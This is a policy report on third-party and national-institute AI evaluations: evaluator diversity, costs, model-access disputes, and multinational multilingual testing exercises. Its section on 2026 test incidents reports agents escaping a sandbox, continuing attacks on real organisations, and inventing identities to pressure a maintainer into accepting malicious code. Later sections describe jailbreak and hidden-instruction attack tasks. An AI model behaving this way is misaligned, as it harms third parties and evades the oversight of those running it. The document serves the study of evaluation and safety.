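If evaluators think alike, adding more of them has an effect similar to that in the table's shared-tools column. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar argument by Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group. They see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. The two groups often know one another professionally and socially and have similar ideas about what makes AI risky. Bogen and her co-authors fear an ideological "monoculture" that would weaken scrutiny of evaluators' methods and findings.

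Evaluators with the same outlook may choose the same risks to examine, which reduces coverage, or trust the same methods, which gives them common blind spots. There is better evidence for the loss of coverage. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluations concentrate on what text models can do and neglect how people interact with AI and how it affects society. They also want evaluation teams to include people with local or practical knowledge, such as disabled people for accessibility tests. Several of them belong to organisations that evaluate AI in everyday settings and would benefit if evaluations had a wider remit, but the record of tests on unreleased models fits their complaint.

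Brundage and colleagues divide the risks that auditors should cover into four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security (including theft of the model), and social effects such as addiction to AI. The four outside organisations in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card specialise in dangerous capabilities, autonomy or deception, which fall under the first two categories. None specialises in social effects. Within those categories, though, the four do fairly different work, and a specialist in pathogens is unlikely to share all the blind spots of a specialist in network intrusion.

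It is much harder to establish whether evaluators also miss the same flaws. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied the similar claim that AI models agree too often. The size of the effect depended on how much agreement the analyst expected, and under some assumptions it almost disappeared. Anyone measuring a monoculture of evaluators would have the same difficulty, since two evaluators can agree because they share a bias or because they are both right. The social ties and shared opinions behind the entanglement argument are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how many flaws the field has missed.

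The usual reply is that some sameness is useful, because shared methods make results comparable. UK AISI, for example, could compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 because both had attacked the same simulated network. Two evaluators using different simulated networks could not have made that comparison. Many speakers at the workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* wanted more standardised and better coordinated evaluations, with common terms. In 2026 the international Network of institutes completed its first best-practice guidance, which UK AISI presents as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators.

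Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different kinds of sharing. Evaluators can agree to report the exact version of a model, the number of attempts and the uncertainty of each estimate without limiting what anyone looks for. The AI Security Institute lists uncertainty estimates among the Network's agreed practices. It also lists attention to different languages and cultures, which should increase coverage. Shared tasks and test environments are riskier. A small set of common tasks would be worth having for comparisons over time, if evaluators still spent much of their effort on their own tests.

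Shared tests also have a security problem. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, including test questions they deliberately keep private. If these questions leak, developers may train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and later scores will overstate the model's ability. A leak from a test that every evaluator uses spoils all their results, rather than just one evaluator's.

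### The cost of an evaluation

Few prices for single evaluations have been published, but the available figures suggest that much of the money goes on building the tests. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that its evaluation suites had taken "thousands of hours". If that meant 5,000 hours, the work would take one person nearly three years and cost about $1 million, based on the $350,000 a year per technical employee that the Institute for Progress assumes for CAISI.

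Running the tests costs less. Some outside evaluators get no access to a model before its release, while others may get less than a week or more than 20 business days. Five people working for 20 business days would cost about $135,000 at the same rate. Computing costs vary more. UK AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview could have used up to a billion tokens in total, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. That is less than the staff cost, but other tests may need far more computing power.

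These costs encourage evaluators to borrow existing test suites. Borrowing avoids most of the expense, but it is also the kind of replication most likely to repeat the original tests' blind spots. An evaluator that builds its own tests adds more, but somebody has to pay for the thousands of hours that takes.

Evaluations also go out of date as developers release new models. Kalkar and colleagues cite a release tracker on which leading developers average about two months between models, and they argue that evaluators should reassess each updated version. If five developers each released six models a year, and evaluators examined every model for each of Brundage and colleagues' four risk categories, they would carry out 120 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took five people 20 business days, the work would need about ten full-time teams and cost roughly $16 million, excluding the development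 of new tests and any testing in a second language. A government could afford this, but it would occupy about 50 specialists.

The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the contractors they already use, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A new organisation that recruits from existing evaluators therefore adds little capacity. Apollo Research argues for concentrating scarce expertise in fewer organisations. Detecting whether a model is scheming (secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) requires skills that developers do not need for building products, so one outside evaluator can gather the experts and spread their work over several companies. Apollo sells this kind of expertise and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the economic argument is sound for rare skills, provided that several developers give the same evaluator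 access.

Each evaluator also adds work for the developer, whose engineers have to arrange access, answer questions and deal with the findings. Evaluations can delay a release as well. If five evaluators each needed four weeks and worked one after another, the developer would wait 20 weeks, longer than the usual gap between two models. If they worked at the same time, it would wait only four weeks, but its engineers would have to support all five at once.

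Every additional evaluator that receives sensitive material also adds staff and computers from which it could leak. A tester with ordinary API access cannot copy the model's weights through normal use, but one with deeper access may hold details of training methods and safeguards that a competitor or attacker would want. Bucknall and colleagues call for protection for both sides, so that developers need not reveal more than a test requires and evaluators need not reveal their private questions.

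### Incidents during tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test also attacked third parties. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation through a previously unknown software vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The intrusion involved about 17,600 recorded actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Meta disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

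Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) identifies the supplier of the test environment as Irregular, one of the independent evaluators named in the GPT-5 system card.

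The three Claude models reacted differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued its attack. Mythos 5 realised that it was on the live internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although Anthropic thought even this model had gone too far. The accident showed how each model behaved after reaching real systems, which the planned exercise was not designed to test.

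OpenAI had a similar accident in an environment run by the same contractor. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model exploited a basic vulnerability in a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). The target's fictional name happened to match a real web address. SC Media reports that Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to a single problem in one test scenario, and said it had fixed the problem and told those affected.

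Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that rate is of limited use for predicting the next accident, because incidents were presumably much more likely in runs that used the faulty scenario than in other runs. A single error at one supplier affected two competing developers, which is more informative than the rate.

Sharing a supplier changes how accidents cluster more than it changes their average number. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each test site has a 5% chance of a serious accident in a year. Five customers with separate sites have a 23% chance of at least one accident, but only a 3 in 10 million chance that all five have one in the same year. If they share a site, the chance of any accident falls to 5%, but an accident may force all five to stop testing at once and check whether their earlier results are still valid.

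A shared supplier can still be the safer choice if it spends more on security than five small evaluators could. Customers then need some way to learn about faults after the contract has ended. SC Media proposes that evaluators record the configuration they use for every evaluation. An evaluator that discovered a mistake three months later could then tell each customer whether it had affected that customer's tests.

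An incident at UK AISI shows the risk of adding a separate testing site. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

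In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The institute noticed only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

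Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe the task was impossible within its limits. AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, though some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

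The incident can be used to argue for or against having another public tester. Eastern Eye reports that critics in 2023 thought the institute might duplicate the companies' work, but in this case the institute found sustained deception that it had not expected. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying and sharing such behaviour was exactly what the institute was for. This is a fair defence of the discovery but a weaker one of the test conditions, since the institute could have learned much the same with monitoring that stopped the agent at its first message to a stranger. In its report, the institute admits that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

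The accident also reduced evaluation coverage. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation activity only around 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had also paused the evaluations affected by its incidents. Evaluators in other countries could in principle have filled the gap, but only if they did not depend on the same supplier or have the same weaknesses. This is an argument for having more than one evaluator capable of such work.

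Before the restart, UK AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to tighten its controls on internet access, start monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassess the design of its tests and their environments (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had also planned an independent review by METR, which would be a useful form of replication because an evaluator is badly placed to judge its own accident. New evaluators that want to run similar tests will need comparable controls, and much of the cost will be the same whether they test one model a year or thirty.

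## How national institutes get access to models

Good test facilities are of little use before a release if an institute cannot get the model. If it waits for the general release, attackers can get the model at the same time. Earlier access depends on the developer's consent, and the events of September 2026 showed that a foreign institute may also need the US government's. An institute may still need consent after launch if the developer supplies the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models.

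### What the voluntary agreements provide

UK AISI receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Until September 2026, ministers could describe its access as almost complete. In May, a minister called it one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to a parliamentary transcript on Westminster Brief. In June, the government told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

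National institutes can get more access to models than customers do. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). NIST reports that developers also frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements cover research and tests both before and after release. Staff from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security experts.

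Neither institute can make a developer act on its findings, and NIST describes the product improvements that follow from CAISI's work as voluntary. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements gives no duration or notice period. A change of government can also change the terms. According to the announcement, CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

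In practice, the British arrangements end when a developer stops sending models. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a question about whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a bank's lending software better than an unreleased frontier model, which has no point of use yet.

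In August 2026 the US added a second voluntary scheme, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June. It tests only whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the tests take place before wide release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, and was discussing the next steps.

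### The dispute over British access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials initially blamed the companies, and the Financial Times reported their concern about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology firms.

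Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, addressed the gap that month when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. He pointed out that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", he wrote, according to Mint. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to track how fast AI is advancing, but weaker if the aim is to find flaws in particular products, since each developer builds its own safeguards.

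Meanwhile, Parliament was having trouble questioning the institute. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that UK AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which draws on Politico's account, the companies had to choose between shutting out the institute and annoying the White House. This was formally only a request, but earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing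 its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had good reason to comply.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. Developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and even then the reversal only allowed Anthropic to share the model. It is unclear whether UK AISI ever received it.

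Narayan also confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence that access had returned to normal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan was cautious about the future, and the Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

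On 1 December, UK AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This was better evidence that at least one of the two companies was cooperating again.

The test used a new practice network called Zero Energy, which imitates a well-defended research company and has no attack route planted on purpose. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for several months.

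The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It did not claim that AI could now reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test would not have supported that claim, because the simulated company had no security staff to respond to an attack and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the institute intended. The public warning came two weeks after the release, so early access may have helped the government prepare its advice, but it gave other organisations no extra time to prepare. OpenAI had, however, put stronger safeguards on the public version.

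### The American and British security arguments

A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before its partners received the models. He added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

There is a sound case for some priority, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in American networks is dangerous to the US until someone repairs them, and each additional tester is another place where a leak or accident could happen. UK AISI's testing accident in July makes that concern more credible, although the official did not mention the accident in his published remarks.

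UK AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the claim of a settled policy. American agencies may have examined those models first, in which case the British tests were compatible with American priority and the important question is how long the American review takes. CAISI has far less money than UK AISI and could become a bottleneck. If the British had to wait for the American review, their results might arrive only as the developer's next model came out. If both institutes tested at the same time and the British shared urgent findings with the Americans first, the US would keep much of its head start without the delay.

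Britain argues that the risks cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone. Mint reports that AI agents reportedly targeted systems including an Australian government website during testing. In late November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack that disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The authorities had not yet identified the attackers. Incidents like these justify sharing warnings quickly, but they are weaker evidence that every government needs access to the models themselves.

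Governments without access disagree about how much they are missing. Members of the European Parliament complained that the EU could not assess its own vulnerabilities because it had no access to Mythos, NL Times reports. The Dutch government said that access to a frontier model is often unnecessary, citing independent research showing that other models can also find software vulnerabilities, according to answers to parliamentary questions reproduced by berthub.eu. That is a fair answer for an organisation looking for bugs in its own software, but testing an older model does not show what a newer one will do. For example, anyone who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the threat to a network like Zero Energy would have concluded that the network was safe.

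The American position could change again. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a White House task force, announced in October, that has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, but he would need American and Chinese support, as enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* points out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise UK AISI to develop work that depends less on early access, such as research on verifying claims about AI systems and tracing agents' actions.

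### What institutes could share with one another

An institute without access to a model can still learn from another institute that has it. When the Network first met in November 2024, its members committed to sharing research findings, the results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what is appropriate.

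Under her method, institutes would first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, capacity or agreement among them. If so, they would then ask whether the information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. They would share low-risk information by default and decide unclear cases individually. They would keep high-risk information out of the Network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally.

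| What an institute could share | Benefit | Main danger | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards and test software | Comparable tests and less duplicated work | Everyone repeats the same mistakes | Share by default |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run difficult tests | A leak shows attackers how to draw out dangerous abilities | Decide case by case |
| Results, after release | A common view of current models | Friction with developers | Decide case by case |
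| Results, before release | Time to prepare defences | Commercial leaks, and developers may stop cooperating | Keep out of the Network |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Early warning that someone may have stolen a model | Details could help the next thief | Keep out of the Network, except perhaps in less detail |
| Access to an unreleased model | Independent tests in more countries | Theft, misuse and loss of developers' trust | Keep out of the Network |

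Sharing of the kind described in the first row is already routine. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. Thurnherr warns that institutes can take sharing too far, because a young field needs some duplication to catch errors, and an institute that has persuaded others to adopt its approach may find that approach hard to correct later.

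A method for defeating a model's safeguards is much less dangerous to circulate once the developer has fixed the problem. Faults in the tests themselves should be shared sooner. For example, a short warning about Irregular's faulty test scenario could have protected its other customers without helping a thief, which is a good reason to use Thurnherr's exception for less detailed reports.

She assumed that Britain, like the US, had frontier developers in its jurisdiction and therefore privileged access to information. That assumption has become much less accurate. By September 2026, UK AISI needed American goodwill to see some of the most important models, which limits what it can safely share. If it gave nine other members its early results for an American model, both the developer and the White House would have a stronger reason to withhold the next one.

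### Could one institute test for everyone?

Sharing results widely enough would let most countries stop testing frontier models themselves. By the earlier estimate, testing the leading developers' new models would take about 50 specialists and $16 million a year. If all ten members of the Network did this separately, they would need 500 specialists and $160 million. A single institute would save about $144 million a year and, more importantly, need 450 fewer specialists, whose skills are very rare. UK AISI's whole budget, split equally among the ten members, would come to about $8.6 million each, less than the US now gives CAISI. Developers would also have only one team to support and one set of computers to worry about.

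Every country could lose its source of evidence at the same time. A government that relied on UK AISI in September would have had no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1. A second institute in, say, Japan would not have helped, because nobody outside the US had the model.

A useful backup therefore needs a different basis for access. CAISI has one because it is the institute in the developers' home country. The EU AI Office's legal powers would also provide one if they turn out to apply before a model is released.

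An institute becoming less candid would be harder to notice than one losing access to models. A government might hold back a finding that embarrassed an ally, damaged a domestic company or revealed a weakness its own intelligence services wanted to use. UK AISI has a reason to avoid offending the developers it depends on. Other countries would have reason to be wary of CAISI's reassurances, because its agreements are also meant to inform the US government about international AI competition and its mandate includes opposing foreign regulation of American technology. There is no evidence that either institute has suppressed a result for these reasons, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if one had.

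One institute could still sensibly run the expensive, specialised tests on behalf of several countries. The other countries would need enough skilled staff to read its test logs, question its methods and repeat a sample of its work. They would also have to test models in their own languages, which is one purpose of joint testing exercises.

### The UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada have a much smaller arrangement, an AI safety partnership that they announced in May 2024 and renewed in October 2026. According to the governments' statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, they will develop compatible security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

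Staff exchanges would be particularly useful. A Canadian specialist working inside UK AISI could examine the evidence behind a result instead of relying on a summary, and could tell Ottawa if the published version left something out. The UK would get a second opinion from outside its government. Canada's institute, with about C$10 million a year, could arrange exchanges far more easily than it could build its own version of Zero Energy. So far, the two governments have promised only to explore the idea.

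For sensitive reports, the partners plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. This fits Thurnherr's suggestion that trusted allies can exchange material too risky to give to the whole Network. The plan excludes the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which would have to rely on what the two governments chose to publish or pass on separately.

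The statement contains no promise of model access for either country. UK AISI can share its methods with Canada on its own authority, but both countries need American developers' consent to test those developers' unreleased models. Even if the renewed partnership had been in place in September, it would not have given either institute access to Mythos 5.1.

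## Joint testing and the division of work among institutes

The ten members of the Network cooperate more on how to test models than on access to unreleased ones. Institutes can coordinate in four main ways:

1. They can exchange methods, such as test software and advice on settings.
2. They can run the same test on the same model and compare the results.
3. They can split subjects, so that one institute covers a risk or a language on behalf of the others.
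4. They can accept each other's results instead of repeating the tests.

The Network's members routinely exchange methods and have published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models under a shared protocol. They divided the work within each exercise but have not announced a lasting division of subjects, and there is no known agreement to accept one another's results. Such an agreement would require more trust than these other forms of cooperation, because a government would be relying on foreign tests it did not see, while an institute can inspect borrowed software before using it.

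### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot | Safeguards in different languages; cybersecurity | AI agents: data leaks and fraud; cybersecurity |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Other members that ran models | None recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (languages) | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for cybersecurity |
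| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9 (leaks and fraud) |
| Size | 3 benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |
| Disagreement between automated and human scoring | — | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, presents the pilot as a proof of concept for the Network's opening meeting. The leads chose an open model, which anyone can download, so they needed no special access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages and found that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The other seven members gave "input" that the pilot's report does not describe.

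The second exercise was much larger. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main strand, which tested whether models' safeguards hold outside English. Singapore ran both models in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the responses were acceptable, and a third AI model scored the same responses as an automated judge.

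The human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Both models scored within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language, but jailbreaks were a common weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8% and 14% lower in English than in their best other language.

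The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, it disagreed on 5% or less. The judge's most common mistake was to approve a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one user wanted to run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need, and the judge rated this response as factual and suitably cautious.

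The human reviewers rejected about 21% of responses on average across the two models, so a judge that approved everything would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time, close to the actual disagreement rate of 18.9%. The Japanese rejection rate may have differed from the average, but the comparison shows that a high agreement rate can mean little when most responses are acceptable.

The UK led the exercise's cybersecurity strand and ran its tests. France contributed an internal benchmark, and Japan and South Korea translated test material.

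By July 2025, the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task in the strand on leaks and fraud. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In the third, the user meant no harm, but the request was vague or risky, such as posting tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was taken.

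The larger of the two agents passed an average of 46% of the tasks, with a range of 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller agent averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those for chat responses in the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. That may be right, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent could also fail for reasons that had little to do with safety. For example, an agent failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution.

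In the Farsi tests, the models scored better than in English on some harmless requests, including those accompanied by hidden malicious instructions. The Canadian team concluded that the models were worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi, not more careful. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Automated scoring was also less reliable than in the second exercise. One judge disagreed with human reviewers on between 15% and 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on between 23% and 41%. Human reviewers passed about 35% of tasks across both agents. In a language with that pass rate, a judge that marked every task as failed would disagree with them about 35% of the time, less than either real judge did in its worst language. The judges were usually too lenient, for example classing a request to transfer money from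 stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, they were stricter than the human reviewers, so a single correction could not fix the scores in every language.

### How small differences changed the results

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity strand of the third exercise mainly to find out which test settings affect the results. They tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They ran ten attempts at each challenge, then repeated the tests while changing one setting at a time.

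The choice of benchmark affected the results most. With one set of baseline settings, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode challenges and 10.5% of the Cybench challenges, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The difference between benchmarks was about five times the largest difference between models. An institute that used only one benchmark could have judged Model E a capable hacker or an incapable one, depending on whether it used Intercode or Cybench.

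Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its average score fell by about 39%. Model F hardly changed, perhaps because two other settings were already limiting its randomness. The exercise report's summary of key findings swaps the two models, but its detailed results consistently show that E was the sensitive one. South Korea also varied the temperature for the larger agent in the leaks and fraud strand and found no significant effect. Institutes therefore need to check how temperature affects each model before they agree on a setting.

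Chance alone could also make institutes disagree. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode challenges on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45. If two institutes had each made one attempt per challenge, they could have reached different results on about half the challenges without either making a mistake. Repeated attempts reduced the uncertainty, mostly within the first five.

The language results in both exercises need particular caution because they came from a single run. The larger agent passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language, the difference of almost 10 points has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points if the two sets of results are independent. The tasks were translations of one another, so comparing results task by task might give a more precise estimate. The report also gives two figures for English, 57.1% in the Canadian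 chapter and 60% in the French chapter.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode challenge referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another challenge, and in the log the testers examined, the agent could not download a file it needed. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have found another way to solve these challenges, but the results probably understate what the two models could do.

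Translation also introduced faults. If an institute translated a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool, the agent might search for a record that did not exist. Some prompts also had a different meaning in another country. One prompt in the second exercise tested whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese reviewers were based in Canada, where the copyright had expired, so helping the user would have been legal there.

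Other changes mattered less than the testers expected. Changing the instructions had no significant effect on success, and removing one tool reduced it only modestly because the agents found simple alternatives. However, Model F's token use on Intercode rose about 120-fold without the tool for running Python code.

Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. In 2026, however, Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Because any fixed limit will soon be too low, a shared protocol should include a method for finding a suitable one, as Seah and colleagues recommend.

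### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues examined how the Network divided this work. They made one record for each member's part in each exercise, which gave 29 records rather than 30 because the US did not take part in the third. For each record, they noted whether the institute designed any part of the test and whether the published documents show that it ran a model.

| Institutes | Documented model runs | Exercises they led or designed new parts for |
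|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | In all three exercises, as leads | Three each |
| US, Japan | In one exercise, as leads | One each |
| Australia | In two exercises, without leading | Two |
| France | In one exercise, without leading | Two |
| South Korea | In one exercise, without leading | One |
| EU AI Office | In one exercise, without leading | None |
| Kenya | None | One |
| Canada | None | None |

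The lead institutes ran the models in every exercise and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada are the only members with no documented model runs. A lack of money does not fully explain this, since Canada is a rich country. Canada's role was similar to Kenya's, and its staff translated material, reviewed responses and wrote the chapters on Cantonese and Farsi.

Kenya's role grew between the exercises. In February 2025, its staff reviewed responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. In July, they also designed ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, some on phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own criteria. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing content to a test from deciding what counts as harm, how to score it and who runs the models. Kenya gained more influence over the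 content, but there is no record that it gained the means to repeat the test.

The distinction is useful because a list of participants doesn't show it. The Network could describe both Singapore and Kenya as partners in the July exercise, but only Singapore clearly could have run it again the following month.

Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot's report names only its leads. The other reports may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, so an institute with "no documented model runs" may still have run some. The documents also do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but could not, or preferred to concentrate on languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and plan to interview participants, which would be the best way to find out.

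In the July exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that India was not a member and Kenya had little control over the scoring, so the people best placed to notice these failures had the least power to correct them. They do not claim that this imbalance caused the failures, and the results of the two exercises give reason to doubt that it did. Singapore led the strand and wrote the Hindi chapter, but the judges still performed badly in that language. In the February exercise, Japanese was the worst language even though Japan was one of the leads, while disagreement in Kiswahili was 5% or less. The choice of judge and the type of task may matter at least as much as who was in charge.

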